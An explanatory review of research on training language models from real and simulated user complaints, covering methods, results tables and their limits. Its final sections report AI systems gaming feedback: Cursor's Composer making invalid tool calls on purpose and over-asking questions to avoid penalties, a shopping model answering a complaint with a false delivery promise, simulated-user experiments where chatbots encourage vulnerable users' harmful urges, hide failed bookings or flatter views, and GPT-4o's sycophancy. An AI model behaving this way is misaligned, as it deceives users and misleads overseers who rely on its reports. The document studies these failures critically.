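Two further results suggest that the content of the complaints contributed little to DRIFT's gains. When the researchers removed the complaint and the instruction to improve from step 3, the smaller model still scored 51.0 on WildBench after two rounds, compared with 51.7 when both were included. When they used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than users had rated the answers, the larger model reached 59.3, slightly more than the 58.3 it reached with all the real complaints.

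### Rewriting the answer to meet the complaint

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, gave the content of complaints a larger role. Their model uses the complaint to revise the answer that drew it, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the original. The prompt also contains a *persona*, a summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from their earlier conversations.

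The requests and complaints came from 1,268 real WildChat users, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training. A complaint may therefore be about a fault that the new answer doesn't have. For example, if Llama's recipe was already for two, the complaint "No, I wanted it for two" gives the model nothing to correct.

To measure what the complaints contributed, the researchers also trained a version of the model on answers that Llama wrote without access to the complaint or the earlier answer. An LLM judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's history into account. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model, along with the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

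| Chosen answers used in training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Written afresh, without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Revised with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement occurred without the complaints. The complaints added another 5.7 points on the test that used each user's history, but only half a point on AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to individual users. This makes sense if complaints mainly show what individual people want.

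Filtering had a larger effect. The researchers discarded any revision that a separate reward model scored below the original, and applied further quality checks to the pairs. Training raised the score on the first test by about 23 points with these filters and by 2.5 without them. Some complaints were harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request, so following all of them would have made many answers worse.

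Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare 50 pairs of answers each. The raters preferred the complaint-trained model to the untrained one 72.6 percent of the time. This confirms that the gains weren't only a quirk of the LLM judge, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the complaints rather than the rest of the training.

A second method handles requests that nobody complained about. The model writes 64 answers to each request, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst as a preference pair. This version did slightly worse than the revisions on the first test, at 51.3 percent, but reached 77.9 percent on AlpacaEval. Without the persona, the same method reached 77.0 percent on AlpacaEval, so information about the user again made little difference on general questions.

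For mathematics, the researchers had no real conversations, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps, and wrote complaints such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The complaints left out the right answers but identified the faulty steps, which real users often can't do.

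### Finding the words that caused the complaint

All these methods treat an answer as a single unit. If only the quantities in a recipe are wrong, they penalize the cooking instructions just as much. Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a more precise method would penalize the particular tokens at fault.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this by showing the model the complaint in advance. One of their examples is a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects that they asked for yes or no only. The researchers add this objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and recalculate how likely each token of the old answer would have been. If the token at position $i$ has probability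 $p_i$ without the objection and $q_i$ with it, the learning signal is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Suppose the objection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. The signal is +0.05 for "yes" and −3.0 for the comma, so training slightly reinforces the correct answer and strongly discourages the explanation that follows it. The method assigns credit within a single sentence, without anyone having to label the objection as positive or negative.

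The same calculation produces almost no training signal from many irrelevant replies. If someone asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second question barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so the signals are close to zero. The method depends on the model being able to interpret a complaint. In effect, it trains the model to respond the first time as it would have responded after seeing the complaint.

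The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with real users. The models learned from reactions to ChatGPT's answers rather than their own, which the researchers acknowledge biases the calculation. Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, improved its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and did slightly better on tests of instruction following, creative writing, mathematics and knowledge. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Two versions of another model, Olmo3, gained only about one percentage point each on AlpacaEval.

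When the researchers replaced the selected conversations with a random sample from WildChat, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval gain fell from 2.6 points to 1.4. They also tested whether the models had improved just by copying ChatGPT. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers in WildFeedback cut its AlpacaEval win rate to 18.9 percent, so imitation can't explain the gains. This result supports the simpler explanation for SPIN's poor scores, since SPIN trains models towards answers from the same source.

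Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could learn one person's tastes. In one test, a language model played a user who wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 percent after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model adapted to those too. The language model that played the user also judged the summaries, and it followed a fixed description of the user's preferences, so it was probably more consistent than a real person would be.

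### Combining a verdict with a hint

A reply such as "that's wrong" shows that an answer was bad but reveals little about which words to change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combine an overall verdict with word-by-word correction in *OpenClaw-RL*. They designed their system for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on a person's computer, and it trains the model while people use it.

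A judge model reads each of the assistant's answers along with the user's next message, then rates the answer +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neutral. The system can collect several ratings and take the majority, and the result becomes the reward for the whole answer. If the judge finds a useful correction in the user's message, it also condenses the correction into a short hint, such as "avoid bold text and numbered lists".

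The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and gives it to another copy of the assistant's model. This better-informed copy serves as the teacher. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the system goes through the old answer and compares the teacher's probabilities with the assistant's at every position, much as in the yes-or-no example. It makes three changes to that method:

- At each position it compares the assistant's four most likely tokens, rather than only the one the assistant used. The model can then learn what to write instead as well as what to avoid.
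- It limits how far any one comparison can count. In the researchers' main experiment the limit is 1 in either direction, so the −3.0 for the comma would become −1. Without a limit, a few extreme values can dominate the training.
- The judge writes three hints, and the system uses the one whose teacher agrees most with the assistant about which tokens are likely. A vague or mistaken hint can pull the teacher so far from the assistant that training becomes unstable.

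The final loss is the sum of the verdict loss and the hint loss. If a message contains no useful correction, only the verdict loss is used.

The researchers tested the system with three simulated users, all played by a language model. A student wanted help with homework but didn't want it to look as if an AI had written it, so the student complained about bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens on each piece of homework, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" None of them mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first reply was right three times in a row.

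| Method | Sessions, three users sharing one model | Sessions, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training on hints alone was slow, partly because many messages don't contain one. Training on both hints and verdicts took four to six fewer sessions than training on verdicts alone. But when each user had their own model, training on both was no faster than using Mem0 or Cognee, which store information about the user and add it to the prompt instead of retraining the model. However, these memory systems make every prompt longer.

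Training had a clear advantage only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three sets of preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. The shared model also receives three people's messages in the time a separate model receives one person's, which may explain part of the difference.

A simple program could check all three preferences by looking for bold text, counting tokens or searching for "well done!" Real users often complain about things that are harder to check, such as whether an explanation makes sense. The results therefore show that the system can learn simple habits quickly, but they don't show that it can learn from ordinary users.

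### Complaints and purchases in an online shop

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model on real customers' messages to the shopping assistant of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. An online shop can also see what people buy, which is a source of feedback that most chatbot developers lack.

The researchers first rewarded a language model for placing the product that the customer eventually bought near the top of its recommendations. They then trained it on customers' replies. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, sorted the replies into types and wrote a short explanation of what seemed to be wrong. As in *OpenClaw-RL*, a copy of the model that was given the reply and the explanation then guided the training token by token.

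Of the 8,249 examples, only 8 percent were open criticism. In about two thirds, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have inferred from their profile, the conversation or common sense. The rest were rejections without a reason and comparisons between products. The researchers discarded replies that just changed the subject.

They tested the model on conversations held back from training. It ranked the customer's purchase first 27 percent of the time before training, 41 percent after training on purchases, and 42 percent after training on both purchases and replies. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged whether the model's new answers resolved the customer's problem. The success rate rose from about 54 to 60 percent with both kinds of training, and training on replies alone did nearly as well. The model therefore learned what to recommend mainly from purchases and how to respond mainly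 from replies.

The fully trained model resolved 37 of the 65 test cases of open criticism, only slightly more than the original model's 34. Most of the overall gain came from requirements that the assistant could have inferred, where the success rate rose from 46 to 53 percent.

These customers were real, but none of them used the retrained model. The same language model both identified the problems and decided whether the new answers solved them, so any mistake in its understanding could affect both the training and the test.

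In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a men's outfit delivered the same day. The original assistant offered several sets under a heading that promised same-day delivery, but listed each one as arriving the next day. The retrained model recommended sets from at least two of the same brands and claimed that they qualified for 30-minute delivery. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge, marked the problem as resolved. If these were the same products, the retrained model had answered the complaint with a false promise, which the judge counted as a success.

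## Do complaints teach a model anything it could not work out alone?

DRIFT's gains barely changed when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints. Perhaps a complaint only marks an answer as bad, and a capable model can find the fault by itself. Two studies tested this directly and reached opposite conclusions.

### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat in which software had detected a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones people had complained about, answer each request twice. It wrote the *fresh* answer from the request alone and the *informed* answer from the request, the old answer and the complaint.

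A reward model then scored each answer twice, with and without the complaint added to the request. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh against old | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Informed against old | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
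| Informed against fresh | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Old model's next answer against its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

Low figures are expected when the complaint is hidden. If the scorer's input doesn't show that the user wanted the y-axis labelled, the scorer has no basis for rewarding a labelled axis. In the last row, with the complaints hidden, the answers people got after complaining lost about three times in four to the answers they had complained about.

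The 48 and 44 percent results are harder to explain. In these cases the scorer had the complaint, and GPT-4o-mini had written the informed answer to address it, yet that answer did slightly worse than chance.

The old answer may partly explain the result. GPT-4o-mini saw it when writing the informed answer, and more than half of the LMSYS conversations came from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model from 2023. A model revising a poor answer can keep its structure and some of its faults, whereas the fresh answer was written without seeing the old one. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the complaint and the old answer.

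### Training on the rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, using 20,000 conversations for each training run. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 of the longer requests in WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers on both tests.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna / Mistral |
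|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, fresh | 6.37 / 6.02 | 28.9 / 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests with complaints, fresh | 6.53 / 5.87 | 28.7 / 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests with complaints, informed | 6.68 / 5.86 | 24.5 / 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests, fresh | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| WildChat, requests with complaints, fresh | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| WildChat, requests with complaints, informed | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

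Most of the improvement came from imitating a better model. Training on informed answers beat training on fresh answers to the same kind of request in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, but did worse in all four WildBench comparisons, by 20 points in one case. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training on either set of informed answers than it had before training.

Complaints were also not a reliable way to choose training requests. On MT-Bench, Vicuna did better when trained on requests that had drawn complaints than on random ones, but Mistral did not. Neither model did better on WildBench.

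One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. These requests average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 on MT-Bench. An informed answer meets a demand that the original request did not contain, so a model that imitates such answers learns to guess what users want but haven't said. That may help with a short, vague question, but it can make the model stray from detailed instructions.

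The researchers also tried KTO, a method that uses only whether feedback was positive or negative. It makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, without pairing them. KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both datasets. It raised Mistral's score from −19 to 12 with WildChat but left it almost unchanged with LMSYS.

### Planting errors on purpose

In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints do help and that the usual scoring hides it. To be sure what was wrong with an answer, they started with good answers and broke them. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They then had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four ways:

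- **Reversed cause and effect:** high inflation no longer forces the central bank to raise interest rates. Instead, the rate rise causes the inflation.
- **Missing detail:** a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses the word "inactive" and deletes every account.
- **Swapped name:** the answer recommends the wrong programming library.
- **Reversed logic:** an installation goes ahead only if the user is *not* an administrator.

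This process produced 2,000 flawed answers. Annotators checked 64 of them and found that 92 percent were clearly wrong. For creative writing questions, only 59 percent of the answers were clearly wrong, so the main results leave those questions out.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a casual complaint about each error that included the fix, such as "Other way around, X causes Y." Two models, Gemini 3 Flash itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then acted as *improvers*, each revising every flawed answer once with the complaint and once without it. Both models saw the flawed answer each time, so seeing it could not give either revision an advantage.

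A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Improver and type of complaint | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
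| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Qwen's results on planted errors given above come from the paper's text, but its detailed tables give 49.2 and 80.8 percent. With either set of figures, the complaint adds more than 30 percentage points.

Gemini fixed about six in seven planted errors unaided, so it did not need the complaint for those. This result may overstate its ability, because Gemini had also planted the errors, and a model may spot its own kind of mistake more easily.

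Some of Qwen's gain came just from being told that something was wrong. In a smaller test, a bare "Nope" or "Wrong" raised its success rate from 49 to about 60 percent, roughly a third of the gain from a complaint that included the fix. Qwen could evidently correct those errors without being given the fix, but had not detected them on its own. Gemini gained only about 3 points from such replies. Its success rate on reversed causes fell from 85 to 80 percent, perhaps because it changed something that had been right.

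### Why a judge can miss the correction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions directly, this time without seeing the complaint. In real conversations, it preferred the uninformed revision to the informed one by 55 percent to 33 percent when Gemini wrote the revisions, and by 52 percent to 35 percent when Qwen wrote them. The rest were ties.

The judge could reasonably choose the uninformed revision when both fixed the problem, since it might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at just the pairs in which only the informed revision had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34 percent of the 215 real cases for Gemini and 54 percent of the 274 for Qwen. It did better on planted errors, at 55 percent for Gemini and 81 percent for Qwen.

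The judge could detect these errors. It chose the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96 percent of the time, but those two answers differed only in the planted error, whereas two revisions differ in many ways. An improver without a complaint to work from made more changes to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have rewarded them.

A further experiment supports this. Gemini revised an answer without seeing the complaint, then revised the result with it. The judge preferred the second revision to the first by 51 percent to 38 percent. But when Gemini made both revisions without the complaint, the judge preferred that result to the one that used the complaint in the second revision, by 57 percent to 29 percent.

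The researchers also suspect that models fail to recognise corrections they could not have made themselves. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one written with the complaint was right. Gemini chose correctly 88 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but only 72 percent for errors it could fix only with the complaint. If so, a model that graded its own training data would undervalue the complaints it most needed.

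The problem does not arise with every pair of models. The researchers ran a smaller test with a third improver, GPT-OSS-20B, on about 400 planted errors. The complaint raised the model's success rate only from 48.5 to 54.7 percent, but when only the informed revision worked, the judge chose it 95 percent of the time.

A simpler problem is that the judge did not know what the user had complained about. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how withholding information affects a judge on a different task, in which the judge looks for statements in an answer that contradict its source. A judge flagged 80 percent of correct sentences as wrong without the source article, and 31 percent with it. In another test, accuracy without the source hardly changed across three judge models of increasing ability. Using a more capable judge may therefore not make up for withholding the complaint.

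When Liu and colleagues showed their scorer the complaint, the informed answers lost most of their disadvantage but still did not outscore the others. Jin and colleagues found only a small lead for informed answers, even with a judge that had the user's history. Poor judging can therefore explain part of the negative result, but probably not all of it.

### How far the real conversations support the reply

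The results on planted errors are convincing because the complaint describes a known error, so it is possible to check whether the revision restored the missing condition to the database command. Human annotators and the software largely agreed on which revisions had succeeded (kappa = 0.81).

In the test on real conversations, a revision succeeded if it satisfied the user's complaint, but the model saw the complaint for only one of the two revisions. If a user asks for a label on the y-axis, a revision written without seeing that request fails unless it happens to add one, even if it corrects a serious error in the data. The test therefore shows that models can follow complaints, but not that the informed revision was better overall.

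The software's verdicts were also much less reliable here, with a kappa of only 0.24 for agreement with a human check of 63 real cases. Most of the verdicts may still be right, because kappa can be low even when two raters usually agree, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. But even a modest error rate would distort the finding that the judge chose the corrected answer only 34 percent of the time.

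Suppose both of Gemini's revisions really fixed the problem in 700 of the 1,000 conversations, and the software wrongly marked one in ten successful revisions as failures. It would then record about 700 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 63 of those pairs as cases where only the informed revision worked. That would be more than a quarter of the 215 cases, and the judge would have had no reason to prefer the informed revision in those 63.

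The annotators found it too hard to compare the revisions directly because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects, so they could not determine whether the judge was wrong.

Real complaints are also less helpful than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether complaints were relevant, identified a problem and were specific enough to act on. Simulated users' complaints passed in 97 percent of tasks, and real users' complaints passed in 50 percent. Matching the two groups by kind of task barely narrowed the gap.

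### When a complaint applies to one person

Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the roughly 48 percent of real complaints that they considered general, so their set of 1,000 excludes cases like the request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints in this way.

This difference may explain some of the disagreement. An informed answer to the pasta request is a vegan recipe, but a judge that sees only "Give me a pasta recipe" can reasonably prefer the ordinary one.

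People also disagree about style. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36 percent wanted concise answers while 50 percent wanted expansive ones. A model that learned from every "make it shorter" would suit the first group but give the second shorter answers than they want.

Personal complaints are the hardest for a model to work out alone. A skilled enough model could check its answer and find that it had reversed cause and effect or left out a condition, but no model could tell from a request for pasta that the person is vegan. The complaints that contain the most new information are therefore often the least suitable for training a model that everyone shares, because they may not apply to other users.

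Li and colleagues try to use both kinds. Their method, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and sorts them by asking whether an answer could be fully valid without the change:

| Type of content | Example | Share in real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: every valid answer needs it | The recipe should have served two, as the user asked | 19% |
| Refinement: some valid answers have it | Make it vegan | 43% |
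| Nothing usable | An unrelated request for a poem | 38% |

Only about a third of the usable parts are requirements, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered 48 percent of complaints general. These are shares of different things, since one message can contain several parts.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns the requirements as default behaviour. The second takes each new request and the first one's answer as input, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. It receives no complaint about the new answer, so it has to predict from the request whether a refinement would be appropriate.

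Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on real conversations and tested variations on AlpacaEval and IFEval. IFEval uses a program instead of an LLM judge to check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, so a judge's preference for polished writing cannot affect the score.

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% | 63.8% |
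| Requirements only | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Requirements and refinements, both learned as defaults | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Full SLIFT | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| SLIFT without examples of leaving an answer alone | 57.6% | 64.1% |

Learning refinements as defaults did no worse here than discarding them, which counts against the idea that personal complaints spoil the training. But it gained much less than applying them selectively. The version that had no examples of when to leave an answer alone (last row) followed explicit instructions less often than the untrained model did, which fits the explanation for the poor WildBench results.

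### From one corrected answer to new requests

Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they did not train any models to test this. Their improvers could see the complaint while they revised, so adding the missing database condition mostly meant following an instruction. Training has to make a model answer a different request better, before anyone has complained. Training on a corrected deletion command might teach the model to check the conditions in every such command, or only to write that one correctly.

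Kleine Buening and colleagues offer better evidence, since their models learned from users' messages and were then tested on new requests without such messages. On IFEval, Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent and the 4-billion-parameter version from 81.9 to 83.2. These gains are small, but they do not depend on an LLM judge or on imitating a stronger model, and the training signal came only from users' messages.

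It is less clear what the models learned. Qwen3-8B still reached 84.5 percent when trained on randomly chosen conversations, many of which would contain no complaint. It may have picked up general habits, such as paying closer attention to the requested format, more than lessons from particular mistakes. Training on complaints shuffled between conversations would help to distinguish general habits from specific lessons. Shuffled complaints could still teach a model that people dislike long introductions, but not which condition was missing from a database command.

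## What does a system learn when it is rewarded for avoiding complaints?

Most of the training methods so far ran on stored conversations, so the trained model could not influence the complaints it learned from. If a company keeps retraining a system on its own users' reactions, the system can. The lighting assistant, for example, could get fewer complaints in at least six ways:

- dim the right lights more often;
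- turn down requests it might get wrong;
- hide its mistakes, for example by announcing "Done" when a lamp in another room failed to respond;
- flatter its owner, who then lets mistakes pass;
- make complaining tiresome, for example by answering every "no" with a long series of questions;
- serve the people who never complain and neglect the others until they stop using it.

A simple formula shows why complaints can't distinguish between these:

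$$\text{complaints} = n \times p \times v \times c$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests the assistant attempts, $p$ the share it gets wrong, $v$ the share of mistakes that people notice, and $c$ the share of noticed mistakes they complain about. Halving any one of these halves the number of complaints. Suppose the assistant attempts 1,000 requests and gets 20 percent wrong, and people notice half of the mistakes and complain about half of those.

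| What changes | Attempted | Wrong | Noticed | Complaints | Done properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 800 |
| The assistant makes half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 900 |
| It turns down half the requests | 500 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 400 |
| It hides mistakes, so people notice half as many | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 25 | 800 |
| Flattery, tiresome questions or a more patient set of users halve the share who complain | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 800 |

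If each complaint subtracts one point, all four changes raise the reward from −50 to −25, including the one that leaves half the requests undone. Even a perfect complaint detector would give the same result. Some displeasure was always harder to detect, but training now reinforces behaviour that makes it even harder to detect. The system may also lack the abilities to do the task better, whereas it can announce "Done" without learning anything new.

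### Cursor's coding model

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding assistant, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), give the company's own account of how this works. Their reason for using real customers is that a simulation can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. Each cycle has five steps:

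1. Collect billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
2. Convert people's reactions into rewards.
3. Adjust the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
5. If it passes, release it to users.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the training data relevant, because people are reacting to the version being trained or one very close to it.

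Cursor compared versions of Composer in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the code edits that users kept rose by 2.28 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality. The rise in kept edits is reassuring only if Cursor measures them as a share of everything users asked for. If it measures them as a share of the edits Composer made, skipping difficult edits would also raise the figure.

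Composer learned two ways to skip difficult work. Both are *reward hacking*, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example brought no penalty.

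The model could probably learn this, even though the examples were missing from its training data, because the probabilities of all its possible next steps must add up to 1. On a task it usually fails, penalties make genuine attempts less likely, so the steps that never bring a penalty become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

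In the other hack, Composer began asking for clarification instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, so asking scores better.

Asking was also the best policy in the lights example, but there the assistant earned its reward by dimming the right lights afterwards. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though it does not explain how. One option would be to reward a question only if a good edit follows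 it.

### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw in the training setup.

This holds for failures that users notice. A programmer whose assistant keeps breaking off or asking questions can see that the work isn't getting done. But suppose Composer writes code that runs well today and loses customers' data next month. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so Cursor would record a retained edit and no complaint. Cursor discovered even the excess of questions, which users could see, because it was tracking the rate of editing.

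In an experiment at Meta, users rewarded a hack rather than reporting it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn heart reactions. They call the hearts implicit feedback, although people add them on purpose. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on at least a million real prompts each.

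| Weight given to hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user who typed gibberish. Both trained versions also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions.

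The version with the highest weight would have looked like the best of the three if the researchers had relied on the A/B test alone. They found the problem by reading its answers. The 28 percent gain was also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The count didn't measure what users thought of the other 99,872 messages.

### Simulated users who are easy to please

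Saying goodbye too often is fairly harmless. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated whether the same kind of training could produce dangerous behaviour. Because it would have been costly and possibly unethical to test this on real people, language models played the users. The researchers set up four situations in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

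| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as drinking or stealing, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, and will enjoy it at first | Leave out the risks |
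| A user asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, the method that needs only positive and negative labels, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

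Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a population in which only 2 percent of users were gullible or dependent enough to reward this, while the rest rated sound advice higher. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2 percent from the background information in its prompt. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

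This follows from the reward. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98 percent of users, and giving everyone sound advice would lose the approval of the other 2 percent, so a chatbot can please both groups only by telling them apart. The result held even when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking test, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they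 really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a lie, which the user would discover on arriving at the airport without a ticket.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal the damage. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as it had before training, and adding safety examples improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful.

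The experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often this would happen with real people. The researchers wrote the simulated users to be gullible, made the booking tool fail every time and arranged for harmful choices to turn out pleasantly. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice. It is stronger for bookings than for therapy, because users can't object to a booking error they can't see.

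### Flattery that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

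The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are explicit feedback, so the episode is not direct evidence about sighs or typed complaints. But a thumbs-down has the same weakness as a complaint, because people give it only when something displeases them, and flattery seldom displeases them. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

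OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its A/B tests measured user ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had used in training. Users in the tests seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

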